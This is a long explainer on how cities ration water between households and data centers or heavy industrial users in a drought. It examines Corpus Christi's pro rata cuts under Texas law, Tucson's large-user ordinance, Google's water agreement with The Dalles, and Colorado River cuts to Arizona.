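Officials in Corpus Christi, on the Texas coast, say state law requires them to cut every customer's water by the same percentage in a severe shortage. In 2026 they prepared to cut water to households and the city's largest industrial customers by 25% each. This is the closest recent test of how a city would ration water between homes and very large users.

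Those large users were oil refineries and petrochemical plants, but much of the experience applies to data centers. Both run day and night, can take a large share of a city's treated water, and may be unable to cut back much without reducing output. The state law that Corpus Christi relies on doesn't distinguish between them. One important difference is that the city could work out the refineries' shares from years of recorded water use, and a new data center would have no such record.

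### The Texas rule on sharing a shortage

Section 11.039 of the Texas Water Code governs how a supplier divides its water among its customers when drought, an accident or anything else causes a shortage. It doesn't affect priority calls, and the courts have ruled that the state cannot exempt cities with junior rights from those calls.

The section has separate rules for supplies with and without a water conservation plan that meets state standards. Without one, the supplier must divide the water pro rata, based on each customer's entitlement and without favoring anyone, so that "everyone suffers alike" (FindLaw's *Distribution of Water During Shortage* (2024)). With a plan, the supplier still divides the water pro rata, but can base each customer's share on either its full entitlement or that entitlement minus whatever the customer would have saved by running "its water system" according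 to the plan.

The second option, which the Texas Legislature added in 2001, lets a supplier give less to customers that ignored the plan. Suppose a supplier has 135 units to share between two customers, each entitled to 100. One followed the plan, and the other would have saved 20 units if it had. If the supplier divides the water by full entitlements, each customer gets 67.5 units. If it first subtracts the unsaved 20 from the second customer's entitlement, it divides the water in the ratio of 100 to 80, so the first customer gets 75 units and the second gets 60.

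Under either rule, a supplier may still deliver water to someone who has a prior vested right to it. A data center with its own older right might be able to rely on this, but one that only buys city water probably could not.

The section gives no method for working out what a customer is entitled to, and the choice of method could matter more than the percentage. Suppose the town of 50,000 in the earlier example has 6 MGD instead of its usual 8. The data center uses 2 MGD but has a contract for up to 4. The table shows three ways to divide the water, in MGD.

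| Basis for the division | Homes (normally 4) | Other customers (normally 2) | Data center (normally 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage of current use | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Same percentage of entitlement, counting the data center's full contract | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Ranked uses, with the data center last | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In the second row, the data center's share is 2.4 MGD, which is more than it needs, so the surplus goes to the other customers. The data center loses nothing, and the other customers lose a third of their supply.

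### Who counts as a customer?

When a reporter asked why Corpus Christi didn't cut only industrial and wholesale customers, Nick Winkelmann, the chief operating officer of the city's water utility, gave the city's interpretation: state law "requires allocations are applied equally across all customers" (KRIS 6 News, *Corpus Christi water curtailment must apply equally to all customers*). The city's *Drought Contingency Plan* (2025) likewise authorizes the city manager to cut all customers pro rata under section 11.039.

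Big Spring, a city in West Texas, has a different plan, which lets it stop industrial and commercial uses in a severe shortage that threatens public health, to save water for essential needs. Its ordinance ranks hospitals first, followed by homes, schools, fire protection, industry, commerce and recreation. Big Spring applies the pro rata rule only to its wholesale customers, which buy water to resell. A data center there would rank behind homes whether the city classed it as industrial or commercial.

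Round Rock, near Austin, requires new and renewed contracts with wholesale customers to provide for dividing water under section 11.039 (City of Round Rock, 2024).

The Lower Colorado River Authority (LCRA) supplies cities, water districts and industries in central Texas. In a drought worse than any on record, it would first stop all deliveries of interruptible water, including those to a large farming division. It would then cut every customer with a firm supply by the same percentage, at least 20%, according to LCRA's *Mandatory Water Use Curtailment*. An industrial plant that buys a firm supply directly from LCRA would therefore take the same percentage cut as a city. But LCRA lets each city decide how to achieve its own cut, so its practice doesn't show whether a city could cut off a data center before homes.

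Corpus Christi's interpretation fits the words "all customers" and is safer for a city that expects refineries to sue. Other parts of the statute fit wholesale buyers better, since a household doesn't run a "water system" and seldom has a contract for a fixed amount. The state's rule on wholesale suppliers' drought plans (30 Tex. Admin. Code § 288.22) also cites section 11.039 for pro rata cuts to wholesale customers. A court could reasonably accept either interpretation, so a Texas city that cut off a data center first would take a legal risk.

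### The 25% plan

Industry accounts for more than half of the water used in the seven-county region that Corpus Christi supplies, according to Martinez (2026), in *Floods delay Corpus Christi’s water emergency until 2028*. Four of the largest refineries and petrochemical plants used a combined average of 818.6 million gallons a month from 2022 through 2024. All residential customers together used 374 million in April 2026 (Webb (2026), in *Parched Corpus Christi threatens to cut off water to refineries*). Cutting both amounts by 25% would save about 205 million gallons a month at the four plants and 94 million in homes.

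The city's drought plan calls for a Level 1 Water Emergency when the city is within 180 days of being unable to meet demand. This is more severe than the ordinary drought stages, which mostly limit outdoor watering. Each customer would get an allotment 25% below its baseline, a monthly amount that represents its normal use.

The utility first proposed a household baseline of 7,000 gallons a month, which would have left 5,250 after a 25% cut. Winkelmann said it made no sense to "artificially raise a number." A week later the city manager, Peter Zanoni, recommended 8,000, which left 6,000 after the cut. He cited no new data. He said about 30% of residential customers were using more than 5,250 gallons, and that 6,000 was a round number that suited the city's billing, according to KRIS 6 News' *City reverses course on residential water baseline*.

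The city council gave the plan initial approval by 7 votes to 2 on May 12, and final approval on June 2 (City of Corpus Christi's *City Council Gives Final Approval of Level 1 Water Emergency Policies* (2026)). The final version gives every house the same baseline but sets other customers' baselines individually. Large users' baselines are based on their average use from 2022 through 2024 and vary by season. The city uses 2021 through 2023 for ordinary businesses and 2023 through 2025 for apartment buildings. For all three groups, it leaves out the lowest of the three years' figures for each calendar month.

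### How past use can favor heavy users

Large users' baselines depend on past use, so a plant that used more water in the baseline years gets a larger allotment. The table compares two households and three imaginary plants that make the same product. The plants' figures are in millions of gallons a month.

| Customer | Baseline | Use now | Allotment | Cut from use now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small household | 8,000 gallons | 5,000 gallons | 6,000 gallons | None |
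| Large household | 8,000 gallons | 10,000 gallons | 6,000 gallons | 40% |
| Plant that began recycling water before 2022 | 60 | 60 | 45 | 25% |
| Plant that never recycled | 100 | 100 | 75 | 25% |
| Plant that began recycling after 2024 | 100 | 75 | 75 | None |

The plant that never recycled gets two-thirds more water than the one that started recycling early. It can meet its allotment by taking steps the early recycler took years ago, while the early recycler has to find new savings. The late recycler doesn't have to save anything more. Crediting its recent savings is fair, but the plan doesn't credit the early recycler's savings.

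Leaving out the lowest figure also makes the cut smaller than it sounds. If a plant used 80, 90 and 100 million gallons in three successive Junes, its average was 90 million, but the city would average only the two higher figures and get 95 million. A 25% cut from 95 million leaves about 71 million, which is 21% below the plant's three-year average.

Zanoni acknowledged that baselines could be generous. He said the three-year average would still give large and wholesale customers more water than they were using, so he didn't expect them to demand higher baselines. If they were still allowed more than they were using after the 25% cut, they would not have had to reduce their use any further.

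A new data center would have the opposite problem. If one used 0.5 MGD in 2022, 1 in 2023 and 1.5 in 2024, and now uses 2, its baseline would be 1.25 MGD and its allotment about 0.94, 53% below its current use. One that opened in 2026 would have no past use, so the city would have to set its share another way. LCRA lets customers ask for a different allotment if the reference year doesn't reflect their current reasonable demand. A similar rule would help a new data center but leave less water for everyone else.

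Corpus Christi would also have to decide which class a data center belongs to. Its plan defines a large-volume user as one that uses more than 10 million gallons a month to turn materials into something more valuable. A data center doesn't obviously do that, so the city might treat it as an ordinary business with a baseline from 2021 through 2023.

Even among households, equal percentages can produce unequal amounts. An apartment building with 100 units that had averaged 300,000 gallons a month would get 225,000, or 2,250 per unit, while each house would get 6,000. Councilman Eric Cantu argued that apartments should also get 6,000 gallons per unit. Winkelmann replied that using each building's history would better reflect its needs, according to KEDT (2026). The council agreed to revisit apartment baselines once it had more data.

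### Surcharges and closed valves

The June plan relies mainly on price. Any customer, including a large industrial user, would pay an extra $4 per 1,000 gallons above its allotment and $8 above its baseline. The household in the table that uses 10,000 gallons would pay an extra $24 a month. The plant that never recycled would pay an extra $100,000 a month if it kept using 100 million gallons.

A large company might simply pay instead of using less water. Zanoni had described industrial cuts as essentially an honor system, but in April the city said state law let it cut off individual industrial users that failed to reduce their consumption, according to KRIS 6 News' *Corpus Christi says it can cut water to industry*. In May, Winkelmann told the council that if a plant exceeded its allotment and couldn't resolve the matter with the city, "we would have to start turning valves." He called this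 a last resort and said he was confident every large user would comply.

The council dropped earlier proposals to fine households or shut off their water for using too much. So although the percentage cut was the same for everyone, the city threatened to cut off only industrial users for exceeding their allotments. Households could still be fined or lose service for breaking other rules, such as the ban on watering lawns.

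### What did large users buy for 31 cents?

Since October 2018, large industrial customers have been able to avoid drought surcharges by paying an extra $0.31 per 1,000 gallons, whether or not there is a drought. Zanoni called this an "insurance program." Eight companies joined, including the refiners Valero and Citgo, according to The Texas Tribune. The fee raises about $6 million a year for new water supplies, which implies that the participants use about 19 billion gallons a year, or 53 million gallons a day.

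The city and its critics disagreed about what the fee bought. City of Corpus Christi's *City Statement* says participants must still obey all drought restrictions. But the ordinance exempts them from city curtailment in Stages 1 through 3, except where state law requires it. They would still have to take a pro rata cut under section 11.039, so the fee did not exempt them from the 25% reduction.

It was less clear whether they would have to pay surcharges in a Level 1 emergency. The utility said in April that they would not. In May, Zanoni reversed that position, arguing that the exemption had applied to the four stages of an older plan and that the new plan did not extend it to a Level 1 emergency. "There's interpretation," he conceded. The surcharges that the council approved in June apply to every class of customer.

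### Proposition B

On November 3, 2026, voters approved Proposition B, which ends the exemption and requires large industrial users to pay surcharges during serious droughts. Campaigners had gathered nearly 13,000 signatures to put it on the ballot (Baddour, 2026, *Corpus Christi puts industrial water charge on November ballot*).

The measure gave the city 30 days to notify participants, and the exemption must end by the first business day after a five-year notice period (City of Corpus Christi's *One-Reading Ordinance ordering a special election* (2026)). The 2018 ordinance also requires at least five years' notice before a repeal. Clow (2026) reports in *Corpus Christi puts large water users on notice after Prop B passes* that the city had sent its notice by December 7. The exemption should therefore end around December 2031. Baddour, Salazar and Cihak (2026) also report in *Corpus Christi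 Approves Water Charges for Industrial Giants* that the measure won't take effect for at least five years.

Until then, participants will remain exempt from surcharges in Stages 2 and 3. In a Level 1 emergency, the city could still try to collect the surcharges it approved in June.

Proposition B covers "large-scale data-center operations" that use at least 100,000 gallons a day. The surcharge applies only to use above a monthly threshold, which the council can set no higher than 12.842 million gallons. At that maximum, a data center could use about 428,000 gallons a day without paying the surcharge. CoreSite's planned Denver campus, at 235,000 gallons a day, would owe no surcharge under the same rule. A data center using 2 million gallons a day would owe a surcharge of at least $141,000 a month in Stage 2 and $566,000 a month in a water emergency.

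Unlike the June surcharges, those in Proposition B apply even to a customer that meets its allotment. If the plant that never recycled cut its use to 75 million gallons, it would owe nothing under the June plan but at least $746,000 a month in an emergency under Proposition B.

The measure makes water more expensive for large users, which gives them a reason to use less. It doesn't put households ahead of industry, and the city must still follow section 11.039 when it rations water. It also doesn't require the city to break existing contracts.

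Industry may challenge the surcharges before they begin. Zanoni told the council that it had no authority to set rates for customers of other towns and water districts, although the measure covers their large users too. Companies that buy directly from Corpus Christi could go to the state's Public Utility Commission, where they are already contesting the city's current water rates and seeking an $80 million refund.

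### Rain postpones the test

Early in 2026, the city forecast that a Level 1 emergency could come as soon as May. Spring rain delayed the expected date, and by late July floodwater had pushed it back to September 2028. The main reservoirs rose from less than 8% full in May to 42% in August, and the city eased its restrictions to Stage 1 later that month (Flores-Herrera (2026), in *The City of Corpus Christi moving to Stage 1 water restrictions*).

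Corpus Christi has therefore never imposed the 25% cut. Its large users have not had to choose between reducing production and paying surcharges, and the city has not had to decide whether to shut off a refinery's water.

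## What do city rules and contracts for data centers say about shortage?

City rules for large water users mostly control how much water a data center can take in an ordinary year. They rarely settle whether the city can cut off a data center before homes in a drought. A service contract could settle that, but Google's water agreement with The Dalles, Oregon, does not.

A city has the most leverage before it connects a customer, when it can still refuse service or attach conditions. Afterward the customer has a building that depends on the water and perhaps a contractual right to it. The table lists the main tools.

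| Tool | What it controls in a normal year | Effect in a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Volume threshold and water plan | Which customers need approval, and for how much | None, unless the approval includes drought terms |
| Daily cap | The most a new customer can take | Keeps demand lower, but doesn't rank customers |
| Efficiency limit or cooling ban | How much water a site needs | Leaves less water at stake |
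| Reclaimed-water duty | Where the water comes from | Spares drinking water while the reclaimed supply lasts |
| Offset | How much water the customer must replace | Helps if the replacement is available in a drought |
| Refusal or moratorium | Whether a new site gets water | None for sites already connected |
| Service contract | Volume, price and new infrastructure | Can set the order of cuts, if the parties agree on one |

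Salt Lake City limits new non-residential users to 200,000 gallons a day, with exceptions for hospitals, schools and other essential uses (Salt Lake City Council, 2026). CoreSite's planned Denver campus, at 235,000 gallons a day, would exceed that limit. The City of Mesa, Arizona, has a written service agreement that caps a customer's demand and covers the transfer of long-term storage credits to the city. The credits represent water stored underground, so they could help Mesa in a drought, but a cap on demand doesn't establish when the customer's supply would be cut.

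### Tucson after Project Blue

Project Blue is a large data center under construction near Tucson, Arizona. Its developers projected that it would use 283 million gallons of water a year (about 870 acre-feet), according to *Water*, AI Now Institute's guide for communities that want to restrict data centers. The developers needed Tucson to annex their land so that they could get drinking water and reclaimed water from the city, according to KJZZ's *After ousting Project Blue, Tucson adopts new city regulations* (2025). The city council voted unanimously against annexation in August 2025.

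The refusal kept Project Blue from connecting to Tucson's water system, but a city that refuses service also gives up the chance to set conditions. Construction continued outside the city limits, and Mayor Regina Romero has since said that the project's water "is coming from our aquifer" (De Leon 2026, *Tucson council lowers water-use trigger for big users in 4-3 vote*).

Two weeks after rejecting the project, the council adopted the City of Tucson's *Ordinance No. 12188* (2025), which added section 27-20 to the city code. It applied to new customers expecting to average at least 10,000 ccf (hundred cubic feet) a month, or about 246,000 gallons a day, and to existing customers of that size who wanted a larger meter.

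An applicant must estimate its water use and submit a conservation plan. The director of Tucson Water, the city utility, reviews both, and the mayor and council then approve the application, deny it or send it back. They consider whether the project would use water as efficiently as practicable, whether the city has enough water, and whether the economic benefit justifies the use. They also consider whether the applicant has agreed to use reclaimed water for at least 30% of its needs, or another share the director sets, and whether it will give the city rights to enough water to offset its use. Once both sides sign the approved application and plan, these become a binding contract.

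The customer can't use more than 120% of the approved amount in any year. If the council had approved Project Blue for 283 million gallons, the limit would have been about 340 million, and a drought would not have lowered it. The director can suspend service to a customer that exceeds its limit or ignores its plan, but a data center that complies with both is not in violation, even when the city is short of water.

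The ordinance therefore sets a data center's normal water use but not its priority in a shortage. The review criteria are broad enough that the council could probably insist on drought terms before approving a project, but the ordinance doesn't require any. The omission could soon matter, because Tucson has for the first time ordered less Colorado River water than it is entitled to (Kimbel-Sannit, 2026, *Tucson's new water math*).

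#### Would a lower threshold help?

Nobody applied under the ordinance in its first year. Council member Kevin Dahl took this as a sign that no big data center had dared to apply. In *Kicking the water can* (Kimbel-Sannit, 2026), critics said the threshold was too high to regulate much. The conservation nonprofit Watershed Management Group wanted to lower it to 2,500 ccf. According to De Leon, the group counted 56 existing customers at or above that level and only 15 above 10,000 ccf.

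In September 2026 the council voted 4 to 3 to lower the threshold to 8,500 ccf. It also told staff to return within 120 days with a proposal to require conservation plans from customers using more than 5,000 ccf. Romero argued that even the old threshold would apply to any data center, because data centers use about 32,000 ccf a month. That is close to Project Blue's projected use, but CoreSite's Denver campus would use only about 9,600 ccf a month. A data center using that much water in Tucson would have been below the old threshold but above the new one.

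The new threshold leaves another gap because it averages use over the year. It allows a data center to use about 76 million gallons a year without the council's approval. A data center that used dry cooling most of the time could evaporate nearly all of that water on the 100 hottest days, or about 760,000 gallons a day.

*Tucson City Council tightens large water user rules slightly* (Casanova, 2026) reports that residents also asked the council to make new large users replace two gallons for every gallon they consume, and to stop approving such users during extreme drought. The council adopted neither proposal. A pause on approvals would have stopped new demand from making a drought worse, but data centers already connected would have kept their water.

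#### Fines or shutoffs?

Tucson can fine a customer that breaks the ordinance up to twice the charges for the water involved, and up to 20 times those charges for a fourth violation. Kimbel-Sannit called the fines relatively minor for a massive data center. Conservation groups wanted the city to shut off the water instead.

The ordinance lets the director suspend service but doesn't require it. Watershed Management Group's *Stakeholder Ad Hoc Committee Suggested Revisions* lists two opposing proposals from a committee that advised the city. One would have replaced suspension with some restriction on service, on the grounds that suspension was too severe. The other would have made suspension mandatory. Council member Paul Cunningham complained that a customer exceeding the 120% limit still faced no automatic consequence.

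The September revision stopped customers from avoiding the threshold by splitting their use among several meters. It also made notices of noncompliance public. These changes, like the shutoffs the critics wanted, deal with customers who break the rules. They would not let the city cut a compliant data center's water before a household's in a drought.

#### The August 2026 rules

Tucson approved stricter zoning rules for data centers on August 5, 2026, by a vote of 6 to 1. Large data centers must be at least half a mile from residential zones and schools, and developers must study noise, hold public hearings and show that they have enough water and energy, according to AZ Luminaria (2026). The council makes the final decision on each project.

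Many residents wanted a ban. The city attorney's office advised against both a ban and a moratorium, citing two state laws, one of which lets owners sue a city if they believe a rule has lowered the value of their property. Dahl said he was comfortable with the new rules because the council could still reject every large data center. Showing an adequate supply when applying doesn't determine who gets water in a later shortage.

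### Aurora's efficiency rules and Denver's pause

Anderson and Stellato report that the guide for large users from Aurora Water, the utility in Aurora, Colorado, bars deliveries to the heaviest and least efficient water users. But the utility also says in the guide that it is "open to conversations" with developers whose conservation measures might move them into an acceptable category.

If a utility leaves room to negotiate, a developer might switch to dry cooling or pay for reclaimed water to get approval, which a flat refusal would not encourage. But Anderson and Stellato see this flexibility as evidence of the pressure on utilities that try to regulate data centers strictly. A utility that negotiates each case may also find it harder to explain why it refused one company and accepted another.

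On August 10, 2026, Aurora's city council voted 7 to 4 to start drafting rules for data centers, which would include a ban on evaporative cooling. It rejected a broader resolution that would have paused new data centers, according to the Water Education Foundation's summary of a Colorado Public Radio report. The Southern Nevada Water Authority already has a moratorium on new evaporative cooling systems in commercial and industrial buildings, according to the AI Now Institute.

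A ban on water cooling would help households in a drought more than most of the other tools, even though it doesn't set the order in which customers lose water. A data center cooled only by air uses little water, so the city never has to promise it much and has little to cut in a shortage. The ban would raise electricity use, though, and its benefit could disappear if the city commits the saved water to other new customers.

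Denver's one-year moratorium is the kind of pause that Aurora rejected. It leaves existing data centers under the same drought restrictions as before.

### Google's agreement with The Dalles

Google opened its first data center in The Dalles, a city of about 16,200 people, in 2006. Google's share of the city's water rose from 12% in 2012 to about a third in 2024, according to *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026). In 2025 Google used 550 million gallons, an average of 1.5 million gallons a day. That was nearly 40% of the city's consumption, according to Anderson and Stellato.

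In November 2021 the city council of The Dalles unanimously approved a contract to supply water to Google's existing data centers and two new ones. The contract, the *Infrastructure Agreement* (2021), is between the city and two companies, Moraine Industries and Google's subsidiary Design LLC, and runs for up to 15 years. Google agreed to pay for eight water and sewer projects, including wells, pumps and storage, at an estimated cost of $28.5 million. It also agreed to transfer groundwater rights that had belonged to an aluminum smelter on the site. Ehrlich reports that the city offered deep tax cuts as well as water in return.

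#### How much water did Google give the city?

The transferred rights allow pumping of up to 6.01 cubic feet per second, or 3.88 million gallons per day. That is more than twice what Google used in 2025 and nearly as much as the whole city averaged in 2024. According to the City of The Dalles' *Minutes, Regular City Council Meeting* (2021), public works director Dave Anderson agreed that the transfer made a drought less likely to hurt the rest of the city, because Google could otherwise have used that water itself.

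The aquifer may not be able to supply that much for long. Ehrlich reports that the smelter's heavy pumping helped put The Dalles on the state's map of critical groundwater areas, and that groundwater levels began to stabilize only after the smelter closed. Google's summary, *Google's Investment Helps Secure The Dalles' Water Future* (2026), puts the transfer at "over 100 million gallons" a year, while pumping 3.88 MGD all year would produce about 1.4 billion gallons. If the usable annual amount is closer to 100 million gallons, the transfer covers less than a fifth of what Google used in 2025.

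Google also built a system that lets the city treat surplus stream water, pump it into the aquifer and recover it in dry months. Google handed the system over in October 2025, according to Columbia Gorge News. The system could help households in a drought if earlier wet seasons left enough water to store.

The city now wants to raise a dam and more than triple the size of its reservoir, at a cost of about $70 million. Officials deny that Google is the reason, but Ehrlich found that the city's water plan projects at least 1 million gallons a day for an unnamed industrial user, the amount she reports Google uses. The reservoir is part of about $260 million in planned improvements. Google's taxes and other payments should cover almost a quarter of that, and loans and higher water rates would pay for the rest.

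#### What did the city promise?

Section 6.6 of the agreement requires the city to provide Google with a "sufficient, reliable, and adequate water supply," but only "within its reasonable ability to do so." This duty also depends on either the transfer of the rights or the city being satisfied that it has enough water from other sources. The agreement doesn't rank Google against households in a shortage or set a percentage cut. It leaves a 2015 agreement between the city and Google in force, so any drought terms in it would still apply.

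Residents asked in 2021 whether Google would get first use of the water. Anderson replied that "public health and safety always comes first." That is a statement of city policy, but the 2021 agreement contains no such rule. Even if it did, residents could not sue under the agreement to enforce the rule, because only the city and Google have rights under it.

In September 2026, after a record-low snowpack and a wildfire that burned into the basin of one of its main water sources, the city asked customers to save water by letting their lawns go dormant and taking shorter showers. The request did "not apply to water used for commercial and industrial operations," according to *Voluntary Water Restrictions Start September 8, 2026*, an announcement from the city's public works department (Hoyenga, 2026).

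The restrictions were voluntary, so nobody lost water. The city expected savings on lawns and in homes to be enough until the autumn rains. But it asked households to use less water indoors and did not ask Google, which uses more than a third of the city's supply, to cut back in its operations. The announcement did not give Google's contract as the reason, and it exempted other businesses too.

### Firm and interruptible service

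A contract can affect how soon a data center loses water in a shortage by making its supply firm or interruptible. With firm service, the utility promises to deliver the water except in circumstances the contract describes. With interruptible service, the utility can stop deliveries to the data center before it cuts firm customers' water, usually in return for a lower price. Even firm service doesn't guarantee a full supply. For example, the Lower Colorado River Authority plans to reduce deliveries to its firm customers in an extreme drought.

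Suppose the town of 50,000 in the earlier example has 6 MGD instead of its usual 8, and its data center normally uses 2. The table shows the result in MGD under four sets of terms. In the third row, the city stops the interruptible half of the data center's supply and then cuts all remaining demand by the same percentage.

| Data center's terms | Data center (normally 2) | All other customers (normally 6) |
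|---|---|---|
| Firm, delivered in full | 2 | 4 |
| Same percentage cut as everyone else | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Half firm, half interruptible | 0.86 | 5.14 |
| All interruptible | 0 | 6 |

The other customers lose a third of their water in the first case and none in the last. But interruptible service protects them only if the data center can stop using the water. It might switch to dry cooling, move computing work to another site or draw on its own storage. Storage would help most in a short emergency, because replacing 2 million gallons a day through three months of drought would take about 180 million gallons.

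If the data center has no backup for city water, the city might hesitate to interrupt the supply, particularly if the site supports a hospital or an emergency service. A useful contract would therefore require a working backup, require tests of it, and specify how much notice the city must give. It would also define what triggers an interruption, such as a drought stage or a reservoir level, so that the two sides don't have to argue about it during the drought.

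At Tucson's August hearing, Krista Romero, a doctoral student, pointed out that the Texas grid operator can cut electricity to large users in emergencies, according to AZ Luminaria. The Tucson ordinance gives the city no equivalent authority over water.

### What does a city risk by breaking a firm contract?

A city that cuts water to a customer with a firm contract could face a claim for damages. The customer might seek lost profits, the cost of replacement water or the cost of extra electricity for dry cooling, depending on what the contract and state law allow. Some contracts exclude lost profits, which would make a cut much cheaper for the city. The city would also lose revenue from one of its largest customers, just when it may need money for emergency supplies.

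Cities have defenses against claims that they breached a water contract with a data center. State law may override the contract in an emergency, and courts are generally reluctant to let a contract stop a city from protecting public health. The contract itself may also excuse the city, for example through a *force majeure* clause, which applies when an event beyond a party's control prevents it from performing.

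The clause in The Dalles' agreement covers fire, flood and other outside events. It doesn't mention drought, but the list isn't exhaustive, so the city could argue that a severe drought qualifies. Google could reply that a city in a dry region should expect low flows and plan for them. Even if the clause applied, the city would have to work diligently to restore the supply.

The words "reasonable ability" may give the city a better defense. If it had to cut Google's water to keep drinking water running, it could argue that supplying both was beyond its ability. That argument would be weaker if the city let other customers water their lawns. If the city lost, it might owe Google a large sum, because each party agreed to cover the losses its breach causes the other, within the limits of Oregon law.

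The agreement also forbids the city from discriminating against Google when it sets water rates. A drought surcharge aimed only at Google would probably violate that term. The same surcharge on every large user would be easier to defend, although Google might still object if it paid nearly all of the surcharge.

### Why developers want a firm supply

The Dalles agreement records that Google was "unwilling to risk substantial commitment of private capital" without assurances of enough water and sewer capacity. A data center can cost billions of dollars and operate for decades, and its cooling system is expensive to replace. An owner that can't rely on city water may have to build a second cooling system that sits idle most of the year.

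Developers can also argue that they have paid for a secure supply. Google financed the new infrastructure and gave up water rights it could have used. If the city cut Google's water first in a shortage, the company would have been better off keeping the wells. Anderson told the council in 2021 that without the agreement, Google or another industry could use the wells as it wanted, according to OPB (2021). A city that offers no assurances may lose both the investment and any control over a company's private supply.

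This argument is strongest for water that the developer adds. If Google's rights and projects reliably produced 1.5 MGD in a drought, the city could supply Google without taking water from households. If they produced only 0.5 MGD, supplying Google in full would take another 1 MGD from shared sources. A contract could guarantee only the added water and let the city interrupt the rest. The developer would then know how much backup cooling to build.

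A city that builds pipes and treatment plants for a data center can be left with the debt if the company leaves or uses less water than it forecast. The California Water Association, a group of regulated utilities, says in *What You Need to Know About Data Centers & Water* that existing customers come first and that developers should bear such costs. It wants utilities to commit water only after showing that they have enough supply and capacity. That protects existing customers when a data center connects, but those customers would still need a rule for later droughts.

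### What residents could not see

The public can't judge a promise of water without knowing how much was promised. In The Dalles, Exhibit C of the city's agreement with Google gives the expected volumes, and both parties agreed to keep it confidential as far as the law allowed. The city also agreed to discuss the deal in closed sessions where possible and to help Google protect its trade secrets. OPB (2021) reported that, before the council voted, officials would not reveal how much water Google had requested.

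The Oregonian had asked for records of Google's water use. The city tried to withhold them, and the county's district attorney ruled against it. The city appealed by filing a lawsuit, and Google paid the legal costs. The city eventually settled and released the records. Ben Townsend, a Google infrastructure executive, told Ehrlich that the company had been trying to protect the physical security of critical operations.

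Councilors said that officials had answered their questions, but residents had to trust the city's assurance that it could supply Google without leaving them short. The promised volume was secret, so residents could not compare it with the city's supply in a dry year. The secrecy also made it harder to ask for drought terms, because nobody outside the negotiations knew how much water those terms would need to cover.

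Project Blue caused a similar dispute in Tucson, where nondisclosure agreements had hidden details of the project from the public. Tucson's ordinance now makes a large user's application and conservation plan public records, and the council must consider them at a regular meeting. So before the city signs the contract, residents can see how much water a data center wants and whether it has accepted any cuts in a drought.

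## How would a Colorado River cut reach homes and data centers in Arizona?

A Colorado River cut reaches Arizona homes and data centers in four steps. The federal government sets the total, the states divide it, a canal operator applies its own ranking of users, and each city decides how to replace the lost water and which customers must use less. Only the city can treat a household differently from a data center on the same city system. Phoenix expects to cover its 2027 losses with backup supplies, so most customers will probably notice the cut first on their bills.

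### Why Arizona's canal ranks behind California

The Central Arizona Project (CAP) carries river water 336 miles to the Phoenix and Tucson areas, according to WNYC's *Arizona's taps won't run dry, but water bills will go up*. California's members of Congress supported building it only if its water rights ranked behind their state's, and the Colorado River Basin Project Act of 1968 wrote that ranking into law. In a shortage, CAP can lose all its river water before California has to give up any of its basic 4.4 million acre-feet a year.

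Other Arizonans are better protected. Many farms in western Arizona hold older rights, and the online guide *Colorado River Shortage* predicts that most right holders there will lose relatively little. The Bureau of Reclamation estimated that Arizona users with priorities equal to or higher than CAP's would take about 1.17 million acre-feet in 2026, out of the state's normal 2.8 million. The state's water director said in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona faces 30% Colorado River water cut in new federal plan* that users whose priority equals CAP's may share the coming cuts.

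### What the federal government decided

The rules for sharing shortages on the river expire at the end of 2026. On July 31, the Bureau of Reclamation released a final environmental impact statement that proposed a ten-year framework to replace them but did not set the cuts. On August 21, the Interior Department adopted the framework in its *Record of Decision* (2026) and issued separate rules for the first two years.

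Those rules, the Interior Department's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), cut the supply to Arizona, California and Nevada by a combined 1.25 million acre-feet in each of 2027 and 2028. The table shows the planned division in acre-feet.

| State | Normal supply | Cut | Remaining supply | Percentage cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 | 2,040,000 | 27% |
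| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 | 3,960,000 | 10% |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 | 17% |

Arizona's new Colorado River cut is 48% larger than its 2026 cut of 512,000 acre-feet. The new cut is 27% of the state's Colorado River supply. ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026) describes it as 27% of the state's total supply, but Arizona also uses groundwater and other rivers.

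The ten-year framework, which runs through 2036, allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet, or 40% of the three states' normal 7.5 million. That may be the source of the "up to 40%" cut in a local account, which doesn't match the federal rules for 2027 and 2028. The Interior Department has not decided how the states would share the maximum cut. If it followed the 1968 priorities, Arizona could lose well over 40% of its river supply.

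#### An agreement worth more than half the canal's water

The division in the table depends on an agreement that the three states had not completed when the department issued the rules. Without it, the Interior Secretary would still cut 1.25 million acre-feet but would divide the cut under existing law, which ranks CAP behind California.

*Economic Impacts to Central Arizona of Reductions in CAP Deliveries*, a study by the consultants WestWater Research, modeled a federal alternative that would have left CAP with 237,000 acre-feet a year. The department did not choose that alternative. According to the Record of Decision, it would have distributed cuts by priority, up to 1.48 million acre-feet including an assumed cut to Mexico.

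The 2027 cuts will total about the same amount, 1.5 million acre-feet, if Mexico takes the 250,000 acre-foot cut that Arizona officials expected in June. But because California is sharing the loss, CAP expects to deliver 895,000 acre-feet, nearly four times as much. Ted Cooke, a former CAP general manager, called the result "as good as it gets" in Axios' *Feds announce Colorado River cuts for Arizona* (2026).

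Mexico has since agreed to take less water, as Hager (2026) reports in *U.S. and Mexico sign new Colorado River sharing deal*. The four states upstream (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) face no mandatory cuts. Know Your Water News' *Record of Decision and Operating Guidelines underscore need for 3-state deal* includes the objection that the framework therefore permits "disproportionate, unlawful, and intolerable cuts" to Arizona after 2028.

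The 2027 figures could also change sooner. If forecasts show Lake Mead falling below 1,010 feet within a year, the Interior Secretary must consult the states and tribes about further action.

### Farms, cities and tribes on the canal

CAP ranks its users by the class of water they hold. It expects to start with 1.67 million acre-feet, lose 75,000 along the way and add 60,000 from wells and a reservoir. Subtracting Arizona's whole cut of 760,000 leaves the 895,000 acre-feet. The Arizona Department of Water Resources' *Arizona Lower Basin Plan Implementation* (2026) gives CAP's preliminary breakdown of that water, as follows.

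| Class of water | Expected supply (acre-feet) | Share of normal supply |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Indian agricultural | 0 | 0% |
| Municipal and industrial | 526,000 | 86% |
| Indian | 301,000 | 90% |
| Higher-priority river water carried by the canal | 68,400 | Not listed |

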